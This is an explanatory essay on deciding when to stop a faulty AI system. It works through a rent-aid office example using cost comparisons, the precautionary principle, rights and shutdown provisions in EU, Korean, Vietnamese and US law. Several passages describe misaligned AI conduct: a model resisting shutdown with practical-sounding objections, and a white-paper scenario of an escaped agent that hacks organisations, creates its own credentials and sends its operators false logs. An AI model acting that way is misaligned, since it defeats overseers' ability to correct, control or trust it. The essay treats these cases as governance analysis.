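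Leaving the system running during a second audit could cause permanent harm. If the fault is real, the system would wrongly refuse another 42 households during the week of the audit, and about four of them would lose their homes. The €126,000 includes these losses, but some people would object to any rule that allows them in exchange for better information.

### Expected cost and its critics

The inequality is an example of minimising expected cost, which means multiplying each possible loss by its probability and choosing the option with the smallest total. Judges have argued over whether such a rule suits decisions that somebody has to make in a hurry. American courts can order a party to stop or continue something before a trial has established who is right, and a wrong order may do lasting damage. In his opinion in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, Posner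 (1986), a federal appeals judge, wrote that the judge should "minimize the costs of being mistaken". A court should grant the order if

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

where P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the court wrongly refuses the order, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the court wrongly grants it. Harm to third parties goes on whichever side it belongs.

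An office that put €504,000 for the first harm and €390,000 for the second directly into this formula would conclude that a four-week stop is worthwhile above a probability of 0.44, when the correct threshold is 0.77. The formula multiplies the cost of the stop by (1 − P), so it counts that cost only if the order was a mistake. But households in the rent-aid queue have to wait whether or not the audit was right. The office therefore has to subtract the cost of the stop from the harm it prevents, which leaves €114,000 on the left side and gives the correct threshold.

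The case concerned a distributor of surgical staplers whose supplier had declared their contract over. Nobody had worked out how much the distributor stood to lose. Estimates of its unsold stock ranged from $10 million to almost $30 million, and it could probably have sold some of that at a discount. Posner concluded that the threatened loss was probably substantial and weighed it against the supplier's. He meant the formula to set out the factors and how they relate, without forcing the analysis into a "quantitative straitjacket". He conceded that judges usually cannot put numbers on those factors.

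Despite that concession, *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure*, a law review article, calls the effort to run court procedure on such formulas "an abomination in theory and practice" and argues that judges should resist any more of them. The title alludes to Jeremy Bentham's proposal to calculate the pleasure and pain that an action causes. An organisation with an AI system has a better case for using numbers than a court does, since it can count its applications, measure error rates and time its staff. But the criticism applies fully to some of the office's other inputs. Nobody measured the €18,000 for a lost home the way one measures a queue, and p is a judgement expressed as a number.

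Expected cost has two more weaknesses. It treats a small chance of a disaster the same as a guaranteed small loss with the same expected cost. It also allows a large enough benefit to some people to justify any harm to others. Supporters of precaution object mainly to the first weakness, and supporters of rights to the second.

### Precaution

The strong form of the precautionary principle holds that an activity should not go ahead until someone fully understands the damage it may do. For AI systems, this means switching off when in doubt. The principle is attractive when a loss would be permanent, because an organisation can usually restart a system it shut down by mistake but may be unable to undo the damage from one it left running. It also gives guidance when nobody can estimate the probability of damage.

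The rent-aid office can apply precaution by considering only the harm it cannot reverse. If the audit is right, leaving the system running for four weeks will lead to about 17 more households losing their homes than caseworkers' mistakes would have. A four-week stop is well within the office's maximum tolerable downtime of seven weeks, so the queue should cause few or no evictions. Precaution therefore favours a full stop over no change, even at a probability well below 0.77. But an eight-week stop would exceed that limit and put homes at risk too, so the office could no longer decide by a rule against irreversible harm.

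A narrower form of precaution still compares costs but also limits the chance of disaster. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) sets out such a rule for AI agents that rely on stored information which may be out of date or false. The agent may act only if the expected loss is no greater than a fixed limit and no greater than the cost of holding back. The probability of a loss above the fixed limit must also stay below a second limit. A separate calculation determines whether to gather more information first.

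The Boeing 737 MAX is a good test of the second limit. The US aviation authority's assumptions implied a 2 to 3 per cent chance of another fatal crash before the software was repaired. A regulator that accepted no more than 1 per cent would have had to ground the fleet in December 2018, however much the grounding cost, while one that accepted 5 per cent would have let it fly. The rule doesn't determine the right limit, but someone can set the limit before anyone knows which airline or manufacturer will have to pay. The rule also doesn't protect against a bad estimate, and the authority's figure depended on a doubtful assumption about how well flight crews would react.

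Precaution can also be applied too broadly. Perez recounts that after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the US Department of the Interior halted deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order because the department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, the number of deepwater permits fell sharply, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Some of these losses affected people who had no part in the accident, and some lasted longer than the halt.

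### Deaths after Japan's nuclear shutdown

The best-known measured evidence against shutting down when in doubt comes from Japan. In March 2011 a tsunami caused a meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Within 14 months, every reactor in the country had stopped. Nuclear power had supplied about 30 per cent of Japan's electricity, and power companies replaced it mostly with imported coal, gas and oil, which cost more.

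Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, asked how many people died because electricity became more expensive. They used monthly figures for Japan's 21 largest cities from 2007 to 2014, and their argument has three steps:

1. Prices rose most where the power companies had relied heavily on nuclear power. In the Tokyo region, which had got 28 per cent of its electricity from reactors, the price went up by 38 per cent between January 2011 and December 2014. In Chugoku, with 3 per cent, it went up by 15 per cent. The government regulated these prices, so they did not simply follow demand.
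2. People used less electricity when it cost more. A price rise of 10 per cent reduced consumption by about 3 per cent, roughly two months later, when households had seen their bills. Most Japanese homes use electricity for heating.
3. Cold weather killed more people when electricity was expensive. The effect appeared at temperatures below freezing, and Neidell and colleagues found none in mild weather, when heating does not protect anyone.

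"Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle", a 2019 paper on Japan's nuclear shutdown after the Fukushima accident, estimates that the resulting rise in electricity prices caused 1,280 deaths from 2011 to 2014 in the cities it studied. Those cities have 28 per cent of Japan's population, so the national figure would be over 4,500 if the rest of the country responded in the same way. The paper compares this with an estimate of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around Fukushima and a projection of 130 eventual deaths from radiation. It concludes that the precautionary principle did more harm than good in this case.

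They also suggest why governments follow it anyway. A nuclear disaster is vivid, while nobody can identify a person who died because of an electricity bill. In the rent-aid office this bias could work in the opposite direction, because managers can see a queue growing, but a wrongful refusal usually looks like any other.

Stopping the other reactors could not save anyone from an accident that had already happened. Its benefit was to prevent a possible next one, and Neidell and colleagues do not estimate how likely that was, so their central comparison is not quite the one a decision-maker needs. The shutdown may still have done more harm than good. Even if it had been certain to prevent a second accident as deadly as the first, it would have saved about 1,360 lives, against an estimated 4,500 lost. To prevent as many deaths as it caused, it would have had to remove a risk such as a one-in-ten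 chance of an accident that killed 45,000 people. Someone who believed the danger was that large, or who gave great weight to the towns that people had to leave, could still defend the shutdown.

Part of the price increase would probably have happened without the shutdown, since prices rose by 15 per cent even in a region with hardly any nuclear power, and oil was expensive in 2012 for other reasons. The estimate of 1,280 deaths covers the whole increase, so it probably overstates the number of deaths the shutdown caused by raising prices. However, the study leaves out deaths from the additional air pollution, which would make the shutdown look worse.

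He and Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, dispute the explanation, finding that higher prices account for only about 10 to 30 per cent of the fall in electricity use. The government's power-saving campaigns accounted for more. They set reduction targets of up to 15 per cent for summer consumption and asked households to use fans instead of air conditioning, or at least to set the air conditioner to 28°C. By comparing regions and years with different targets, He and Tanaka estimate that the campaigns caused nearly 7,710 premature deaths a year, especially on very hot days.

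Their figure is much higher than the one for prices, so it does not help the case for the shutdown. But if most of the deaths resulted from advice to endure the heat, the government could have avoided many of them by exempting old and sick people, or by asking factories to save more. In the office's formula, C(T) was so high partly because of how the country managed without its reactors.

A further criticism is that a count of deaths up to 2014 leaves out two later benefits of Japan's shutdown. The first is what Japan learned about the Tsuruga 2 reactor, which had been off since May 2011. In late 2024, the nuclear regulator refused to let it restart because the ground beneath it may contain active faults that could move in an earthquake, as ABC News reported in *Japanese regulators disqualify a reactor under post-Fukushima safety standards*. It was the first reactor to fail the stricter standards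 of 2013, after more than eight years of reviews that the operator disrupted by making mistakes and covering up data. The second benefit is that the Shika plant had been idle for years when an earthquake struck the Noto Peninsula in January 2024. The earthquake damaged the plant's transformers and disrupted its supply of outside electricity, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *The problems raised by the trouble at the Shika Nuclear Power Station*, but an idle reactor needs far less cooling than a running one.

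Both benefits support stopping particular reactors more strongly than stopping all of them. Geologists could have examined the ground at every plant while the government kept only the doubtful reactors off, and other operators later satisfied the regulator. The journal version of the study is more cautious. It was retitled *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021), and its abstract no longer states that the shutdown caused more deaths than the accident.

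The Japanese evidence is therefore a good reason to reject "when in doubt, switch off" as a rule for long and complete stops of something that people need to stay alive. It is weak evidence about a one-week stop, or about an AI system that customers can easily replace. It also counts only against the strong form of the precautionary principle. The Rio Declaration of 1992, which Neidell and colleagues cite, applies to threats of serious or irreversible damage and calls for cost-effective measures, so governments that follow it already have to consider what a precaution costs.

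### Rights that no saving can outweigh

If the repair took eight weeks and the office could choose only between a full stop and leaving the system on, leaving it on would have the lower expected cost, because a full stop would cost €204,000 more than the harm it prevented. But the office would then knowingly let a program discriminate against one group of the population for two months. Many people would say that no amount of money can justify this, and the law forbids some trade-offs of this kind outright.

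Assigning discrimination a very high cost in the calculation would not capture the objection, because a large enough saving would still outweigh any finite cost. Perez mentions a related result by Benavoli and colleagues, who proved that an ordinary scale of rewards cannot express the rule that an AI system must never disobey an order to shut down. The penalty for disobeying would have to be infinitely larger than any reward. The designer has to give the order lexical priority, ranking it above every other goal, much as a dictionary sorts words by the first letter before the second.

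The office could do the same by first ruling out every option that violates a right, then choosing the cheapest of those that remain. If the audit is right, making no change is ruled out and staff checks are the cheapest option left. Comparing expected costs leads to the same choice here, as it often will when a good partial measure exists. The two rules give different answers when every acceptable option is expensive.

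Absolute rules are hard to apply under uncertainty. If even a small chance of discrimination ruled out an option, the office could use neither the system nor caseworkers, since nobody can prove that caseworkers never discriminate. Someone has to decide how much evidence is enough, which involves weighing the risk of keeping an option that discriminates against the risk of rejecting one that doesn't. But they can at least do this once, in general terms, before a particular saving is at stake.

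Shutting a system down can also violate people's rights, just as leaving it running can. Households that qualify for rent aid are entitled to it, and an office that leaves 1,440 of them without a decision after eight weeks is failing them as well. Making everyone wait is different from refusing people unequally, and that is a reasonable ground for preferring the queue, though the preference is harder to defend to a family that has lost its home while waiting. A rule about rights works best for excluding the few options that nobody should choose under any circumstances, with the rest compared by their costs.

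### Who bears each cost, and who does the estimating

A total in euros does not show who pays. If the audit is right and the repair takes four weeks, the costs fall as follows:

| | The city's budget | Applicants | Who among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | €120,000 | €270,000 | All eligible households in the queue, 720 by the end |
| Staff check of every refusal | €60,000 | None | Nobody |
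| No change | None | €504,000 | 168 wrongly refused households, most of them from one group |

Judged by the city's budget alone, doing nothing is the best of the three options. For the applicants it is the worst.

Defenders of precaution can best reply to the Japanese study by accepting that a stop has costs but distrusting the people who calculate them. The organisation that runs a system normally makes the estimate, and harm to outsiders does not appear in its accounts. Perez notes that whoever profits from a running system may have no reason to interrupt it. O'Brien and colleagues list what an AI company risks by restricting its own model, including lost income, a damaged reputation, lawsuits and customers who move to a less careful competitor. An office that counted only half the harm to households would put h at €63,000 and conclude that a four-week stop could never be worth its cost,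 whatever the audit found. A rule that favours stopping would correct for such a bias without anyone having to prove the bias existed.

The reply is convincing about operators, but it does not settle which side a rule should favor. In Japan, the people who died in cold or overheated homes were outsiders too, and they had no more say in the decision than the people who lived near a reactor. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on why AI systems may be hard to switch off, asks who the "we" in its title is. When other things of value depend on a system, removing it becomes less desirable, and the people who would lose those things have a reason to resist. Some of them will exaggerate their losses, while others, like the households in the rent-aid queue, may have large losses and no way to make themselves heard.

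Correcting the estimate is better than abandoning the comparison. The office could ask a tenants' advice centre, which sees households harmed by both refusals and delays, to review its figures for each. The office could also report the result with different weights. If it counted each euro that a household loses as two, because poor households feel a loss more than a city does, the break-even probability for a four-week stop would fall from 0.77 to about 0.65, but the staff checks would still be the cheapest option.

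An organisation should also be careful if it asks an AI system to draft the comparison. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) includes criteria for judging how a model responds when a user is considering shutting down that model or another AI system. A model fails if it uses practical-sounding objections to avoid the shutdown, such as the risks of a transition, money already spent or users who depend on the system. Some of these objections will be true. The rent-aid queue is a drawback of the transition, and it can decide the matter if the repair takes eight weeks. The office should therefore take the queue's length from its own records and have a person estimate the harm it would cause.

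## When the law decides instead

The rent-aid office can choose the least costly of its three options only if the law allows it. Some rules require whoever runs an AI system to stop it once a certain condition holds, whatever the cost. Others require only that the system can be stopped, or leave the decision to an authority or a court, which may weigh the costs differently from the office.

### Who must stop a system under the EU AI Act

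The strictest stopping duties in the European Union's AI Act concern high-risk systems. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, so the rent-aid system would count as high-risk if the city were in the EU.

Article 14 requires the provider to build a high-risk system so that its overseers can interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. The provider also has to explain the procedure in the instructions for use. This does not oblige anyone to press the button, and the Act's preamble lets the overseer decide "if, when and how to intervene", so an organisation can still weigh costs at this point. Perez notes that no public authority has any power over the button.

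Article 26(5) gives the deployer far less freedom. A deployer that has reason to think the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even if staff follow the instructions, must suspend its use. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale. The article has no exception for a stop whose costs exceed the damage it prevents, and no provision for subtracting the mistakes that the deployer's own caseworkers would make. Suppose the office saw a 30 per cent chance that its audit was right. By its own figures, a four-week stop would not be worthwhile, because the break-even probability is 77 per cent. But a 30 per cent chance is probably reason enough to think that the system *may* present a risk.

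It is less clear whether a partial stop would satisfy the article. An office that holds back refusals but lets the system approve applications is still using the system, though it could argue that it has suspended the only use that presents a risk. If that argument failed, the law would require a full stop, even though that costs several times as much as staff checks and applicants would bear most of the cost. When it reports the fault, the office should ask the authority whether a partial stop is enough.

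The provider has more choice. If it has reason to think its system breaches the Act, it must act at once under Article 20, but it may correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, whichever is appropriate. It must also inform its deployers. Perez points out that the Act sets the order in which these parties tell each other about a problem but not the order in which they act, and that nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped running. The provider's duties can pass to an organization that cannot easily carry them out. For example, a city that puts its name on a high-risk program it has bought becomes the provider in law, even if the software firm still operates the model.

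Articles 79 to 83 of the Act give national authorities their powers. If a system presents a risk and breaches the Act, the authority must order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within a set period of at most 15 working days. If the operator does not comply, the authority must restrict or prohibit the system. Fifteen working days is three weeks, so an office facing a four-week repair could not wait for the provider to finish. If a system complies with the Act but is still dangerous, the authority must require "all appropriate measures" to remove the risk, which could include a partial stop. Even a persistent formal fault, such as missing documentation, can lead to a recall.

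Article 93 lets the European Commission require providers to restrict, withdraw or recall general-purpose models, on which other companies build their own systems. The Commission can weigh the costs when it decides whether to act, but a provider that refuses to comply risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A deployer whose system runs on such a model has no say in the decision and may lose the system even if its own use was harmless.

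### Which of these rules apply in December 2026

In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It gave as reasons that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the bodies that assess and supervise AI systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns organisations not to mistake the postponement for a general pause, and several powers to stop a system did take effect on schedule in August:

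| Article | Who acts | Room to weigh the cost of a stop | When it applies to a benefits system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, built-in stop | The provider builds it, the overseer uses it | Yes, for the overseer | From 2 December 2027 |
| 20, corrective action | Provider | Some, in choosing the measure | From 2 December 2027 |
| 26(5), suspension | Deployer | None in the text | From 2 December 2027 |
| 79 to 83, official orders | National authority | Some, in choosing the measure | Since 2 August 2026 |
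| 93, general-purpose models | European Commission | Yes, in deciding whether to act | Since 2 August 2026, for a general-purpose model beneath the system |

For high-risk systems that form part of regulated products, such as medical devices, the first three dates move to 2 August 2028.

The national authorities' powers probably have little effect on benefits systems for now. An authority has to check a system against the requirements for high-risk systems, and those requirements do not apply until December 2027.

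The rent-aid office may have even longer. The high-risk rules do not cover systems already in service when the rules start to apply, unless someone significantly changes their design afterwards. Even without such a change, public authorities and their providers must comply by 2 August 2030. If the office keeps its present system without a major redesign, more than three years could pass before the AI Act obliges it to suspend the system on suspicion of discrimination.

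### Korea, Vietnam and a survey of forty instruments

South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has included a provision on emergency shutdown since 2020. The head of any central government agency may require a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". The recipient must comply unless there is good cause not to. A hospital could presumably argue that its patients would be in greater danger without the system, so the exception leaves room to consider the harm a shutdown would cause. But the danger must be imminent and physical, which rules out most cases of discrimination. Perez also doubts that a power spread across central government would work in an emergency. Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister order a company to end a violation, but only after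 an investigation.

Perez considers Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, the most complete national law on who must stop which systems. After a serious incident, developers and providers must correct the system, suspend it temporarily or recall it, and notify the authorities. The authorities can also require a suspension without waiting for the company to fail to act. Like the EU, Vietnam gives existing systems extra time to comply. Most get 12 months, and those in healthcare, education and finance get 18. During that time, the authorities can still request a suspension if they find that a system risks causing serious harm.

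Binding requirements to stop an AI system are rare. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found such requirements in only seven: the EU AI Act, the Vietnamese law, the two Korean acts, two sets of Chinese rules and California's AI Transparency Act. Perez counted rules that let an authority order a stop, require a company to carry one out, or require the ability to stop to be built in. Only three of the seven (the EU's, Vietnam's and Korea's older act) provide a way to halt a system in operation. The other four close off a service or a particular use. In California, for example, a provider has 96 hours to revoke the licence of a customer who has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

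The survey understates how often the law can force a stop, because Perez included only rules written specifically for AI and left out others, such as vehicle codes and employment-discrimination law. An organisation that looked only at AI laws would not have foreseen Italy's data protection authority driving ChatGPT out of the country in 2023 under data protection law, or California's vehicle department taking Waymo's cars off the freeways under its powers over road traffic.

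### Bills that mention the cost of stopping

Very few lawmakers have written AI rules that account for the disruption a shutdown could cause. California's S.B. 1047, which was vetoed, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully and to describe in advance when they would do so. It would also have required them to take into account, as appropriate, the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, but it did not specify how much disruption would justify leaving a dangerous model on.

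The clause would matter more today than in 2024. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that American infrastructure operators are coming to depend on AI for core functions faster than they can protect themselves against the risks.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) was introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power. The Secretary of Homeland Security would write rules requiring these companies to be able to cut off users, suspend particular accounts or shut the system down. The Secretary would have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, as well as graded measures such as slowing a system down or disabling one of its capabilities.

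This duty to consider disruption applies to the rules but not to individual stop orders. After an incident, the Secretary could order action, which would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident", but the bill includes nothing about what customers would lose. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime, and the request would fail if the Secretary did not reply within five days. Disobeying could cost up to $20 million a day. A company at the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from the technology, so it would have little reason to weigh the costs of a shutdown against the possible damage once the order arrived.

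TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reported concerns about business continuity for customers if a company had to shut down its AI system. The company would have to notify users as far as practicable, but Perez points out that the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for switching the system back on.

The bill would not help the rent-aid applicants, because an order requires a listed incident, such as ten deaths, $100 million in damage or interference with a shutdown, and discrimination is not on the list. The House referred the bill to a subcommittee, and it had not become law when Perez published the survey in October 2026. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

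### How American courts weigh a stop

American courts routinely weigh the cost of stopping an activity. Anyone asking a court to halt an activity before trial must meet the test the Supreme Court set out in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). The applicant must show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships tips in its favour, and that the order serves the public interest.

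*Winter* was itself about a shutdown rule. A lower court had ordered the US Navy to switch off its sonar during training whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards, because the sound may injure whales. The Supreme Court lifted that restriction. It held that a mere possibility of irreparable harm does not justify such an order, and that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed the harm to the animals.

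The court's test requires that harm be "likely", so it is stricter than a comparison of expected costs, in which a small chance of a very large loss can justify a stop. Between the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a passenger group that could show a 2 to 3 per cent chance of another crash would probably have failed the test. The Federal Aviation Administration did not have to meet it, because the agency can ground aircraft by emergency order without going to court first.

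A rent-aid applicant would have a better chance in court. A household facing eviction next week can show that irreparable harm is likely, and the court could prevent it by ordering caseworkers to review only the refusals, without switching off the whole system.

Courts can also block an authority's order to stop an activity if the order covers too much. A court blocked the 2010 ban on deepwater drilling because it treated every rig as equally dangerous, calling it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters". When the Department of the Interior replaced the ban with a similar one, the court held the department in contempt. An appeals court reversed that finding in 2013 because the injunction had covered only the original ban.

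Estimates of the jobs lost to the moratorium differ widely. Perez cites a 2018 law review article by Amanda Hale, which puts job losses on the Gulf Coast at roughly 60,000 and the fall in deepwater permits at about 71 per cent. The US government estimated in September 2010 that the moratorium would temporarily eliminate 8,000 to 12,000 jobs in the region. The two job figures may not cover the same losses. The oil spill itself put people out of work, and permits remained scarce after the moratorium ended, so it is hard to say which losses the moratorium caused.

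A regulator that switched off every benefits system in the country because of one city's audit would face the same objection. The shutdown would be easier to justify if the systems shared a model or training data, since they would probably share the fault.

### What American officials can order

No court applied this kind of test before the order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026. The Department of Commerce issued the order as an export control, a type of rule that restricts foreigners' access to sensitive technology, and cited national security. According to Perez, the government has not published the order or said which law it rests on. An executive order on AI that the president signed a week earlier does not provide a legal basis for it, because it does not specify who may halt a model and states that it does not authorise mandatory approval before release.

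The government cited a demonstrated way to bypass the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific finding about the danger. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Supporters of the order can answer that a government may have to act before it can publish its evidence. Even so, without the order's text, outsiders cannot tell whether officials considered the people who would lose access, or whether the law required them to.

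The order worked because Anthropic obeyed it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, examines what would happen if a company could not or would not stop its system. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the electricity fast enough.

The scenario involves a moderately dangerous AI agent that has escaped the control of the firm using it and runs in a data centre whose location is known. In the example, a mid-sized firm rents space in the data centre and adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, creates new passwords for itself and sends the firm false logs. The model's developer cannot switch the agent off because it controls neither the adapted version nor the machines.

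Colgan and colleagues rank cutting the power last among six responses, after measures such as revoking the agent's passwords, having the data centre's operator shut the site down and blocking its network connections. They call it the least precise and costliest option. In a shared data centre, it would also affect customers who have nothing to do with the agent. It might not work, since backup generators and batteries kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their connection to the grid. They argue that the realistic way to compel a shutdown is through the courts, which takes time.

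The best-known federal emergency power over electricity, Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, serves a different purpose. *The President and the Power Grid*, a law review article, explains that it lets the Department of Energy order the temporary connection of power plants and transmission lines in a war or emergency. In the case the article discusses, the department used this power for a plant that regulators had judged unnecessary.

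The Brown finding has limits. Colgan and colleagues leave out emergencies that threaten civilisation, in which officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles. They also assume that the agent cannot copy itself elsewhere faster than anyone can issue an order. And most organisations with a faulty system can switch it off themselves.

Perez found no AI law in force that covers the servers an agent runs on, their processors or their power supply. Perez proposes giving an authority the emergency power to order the companies that control this infrastructure to interrupt a particular AI activity when serious harm is imminent. Each order would have to give reasons, limit the disruption to other users and expire after a short time unless the authority showed again that it was necessary. Officials would thus have to consider the harm a stop could cause before ordering it, and again before each extension.

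### What the rent-aid office has to check first

The AI Act may not require the office to suspend its system before 2030, but anti-discrimination laws already apply. EU law forbids discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin in social benefits and housing, and national laws often protect other groups too. The EU ban includes indirect discrimination, where a seemingly neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage. Such a practice is lawful only if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

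Lawyers would therefore compare groups of applicants with each other, whereas the office has so far compared the system with its caseworkers. Suppose that 150 of the 600 eligible households a week belong to the affected group, and that 45 of the 60 wrong refusals go to them:

| | Eligible households per week | Wrongly refused | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected group | 150 | 45 | 30% |
| Everyone else | 450 | 15 | 3.3% |

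An eligible household in the group is nine times as likely to lose its aid as one outside it. To calculate this ratio, the office has to know who belongs to the group, which its forms may not collect. The EU's July amendment helps by extending to deployers a permission to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary.

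If the law protects the group, the office would find it very hard to defend leaving the system unchanged. Paying rent aid quickly is a legitimate aim, but the office could pay it just as quickly if caseworkers checked every refusal, so the unchecked refusals are not necessary. The checks' cost of €15,000 a week would be a poor defence, because the EU's Court of Justice has held in several sex-discrimination cases that budget savings alone cannot justify unequal treatment.

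A measure can also pass the cost comparison and still be unlawful. Checks that removed half of the excess harm could be worth their cost, but 39 wrong refusals a week would remain. If three quarters of those still went to the affected group, its members would remain nine times as likely as other people to wrongly lose their aid. The office would have to improve the checks or stop using the system for refusals.

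Courts have ruled against automated decisions before, though not always by ordering a system shut down. In 2020 an Italian court held that Deliveroo's program for ranking its delivery riders discriminated unlawfully and had to change. In 2019 an Australian court set aside a debt that the government had claimed from a woman based on an automated assessment. In 2016, however, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let judges keep using COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, subject to warnings about its limits, although journalists had reported that its errors fell more heavily on Black defendants.

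The office also cannot count on doubts about the audit to protect it. Under EU rules on racial discrimination, a household that sues only has to present facts that suggest discrimination, without proving that the audit is right. The office then has to prove that it did not discriminate.

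## The written plan: priority, triggers, authority and restart

Having staff check every refusal is the rent-aid office's cheapest option, and leaving refusals unchecked may well be illegal. The office still has to put its decision in writing, so that whoever finds the next fault on a Friday evening can act without repeating the calculations. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on catastrophic risks, lists what such a plan must settle: what to stop, who can authorise it, how other components will respond, and which functions have to continue by independent means. The plan also needs an order of urgency, a trigger for acting and a condition for restarting the system.

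### Priority

In the priority field, which the Fraunhofer catalog leaves undefined, the most useful entry is a deadline for the stop, together with a rank in case several stops are needed at once. Both depend on how severe the harm is, how soon it begins and whether anyone can undo it. The office might rank four scenarios like this:

| Rank | What the system does | Worst likely harm | When it begins | Can the office undo it? | Stop within |
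|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prints one applicant's details in another's letter | A violent former partner learns an address | With the afternoon post | No | One hour |
| 2 | Sends rent money to the wrong accounts | The money disappears | With the nightly bank transfer | Sometimes, if the bank reacts quickly | The same day, before the transfer |
| 3 | Refuses eligible households | Loss of the home | Usually weeks after the refusal | Yes, until the eviction | One working day |
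| 4 | Approves households that do not qualify | The city loses money | At once | Mostly, by reclaiming it | Two weeks |

Wrong refusals rank third. Severity alone would put them higher, but the office usually has some weeks to find a refused household and pay its landlord. The deadline is still only one working day, because some applicants already have an eviction date and each working day of delay adds about €25,000 of excess harm.

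A deadline for stopping the system is useful only if the stop can be carried out in time. Under Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard* of 2022, which Perez examines, developers state how long a rollback, or switching off a feature, takes to reach every place where the system runs. If the provider needs six hours to stop the letters, the office has to phone the print shop instead to meet a one-hour deadline.

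When one technician has two faults to stop, the general rule is to divide the harm each causes per hour by the hours it takes to stop, and to start with the highest result. Suppose one fault causes €3,000 of harm an hour and takes four hours to stop, while another causes €1,000 an hour and takes half an hour. Starting with the first leads to €16,500 of harm in total, while starting with the second leads to €14,000. A fault that causes permanent harm to a person is an exception and goes first.

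Stopping several of the system's functions at once can also require more staff than the office has. If caseworkers had to check approvals as well as refusals, they would face 1,000 cases a week and could manage 700. The plan should specify that they check all 460 refusals and use the remaining capacity for a sample of 240 approvals, because the city can recover a mistaken payment more easily than a family can get back a home it lost after a mistaken refusal.

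### Setting a trigger

A trigger is a signal or measured value, fixed in advance, at which someone has to stop the system or decide whether to stop it. The break-even points are probabilities, which the office can't observe directly, so it has to turn them into something it can count.

Suppose that every week caseworkers decide 100 of the system's refusals again, without knowing what the system decided. They overturn about 2 when the system works properly, and would overturn about 9 if it had the fault described in the audit. The office expects such a fault once a year, so before anyone looks at the sample, the chance that one began that week is 1 in 52, or about 2 per cent. If caseworkers overturn exactly six refusals, a result about eight times as likely with the fault as without it, the probability rises from 2 to 13 per cent.

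| Refusals overturned out of 100 | Probability of the fault | Cheapest response |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | Carry on |
| 6 | 13% | Check every refusal |
| 7 | 43% | Check every refusal |
| 8 | 78% | Check every refusal, or stop fully for four weeks if checks are impossible |

Staff checks are worthwhile when the probability is above 12 per cent, so their trigger is six. A four-week full stop is worthwhile when it is above 77 per cent, so its trigger is eight.

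A trigger that is too low causes needless checks, and one that is too high lets a real fault continue. A false alarm costs €15,000 if checking every refusal for one week is enough to show that nothing is wrong. A missed week costs €111,000, which is the €126,000 of excess harm minus the €15,000 the office saved by not checking.

| Trigger | False alarms per year | Their cost | Average delay in noticing a fault | Cost of the delay |
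|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 overturned | 17 | €252,000 | Almost none | €500 |
| 6 overturned | Fewer than 1 | €12,000 | Less than a day | €13,000 |
| 10 overturned | Almost none | Almost nothing | 1.4 weeks | €158,000 |

The sampling costs about €170,000 a year in overtime, far less than the almost €3.3 million of harm that a fault would do on average before a yearly audit found it.

The trigger of six is designed for a fault as large as the one in the audit. If a smaller fault made caseworkers overturn 5 refusals in 100, they would reach six in only about 38 per cent of weeks. Slow deterioration is even easier to miss, because no single week looks alarming. The office could therefore add a second trigger of four or more overturned refusals in each of three successive weeks. A properly working system would produce that in only about 0.3 per cent of three-week periods.

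Some triggers simply count events and need no statistics. Perez describes Chinese safety requirements under which a provider suspends a user who enters unlawful material three times in a row or five times in a day. The PAUSE Act, a California bill that did not pass, would have stopped a companion chatbot from responding after a user's second credible expression of crisis within 72 hours, until a human moderator had reviewed the case. Under both rules, a person or a program still has to judge what is "unlawful" or "credible".

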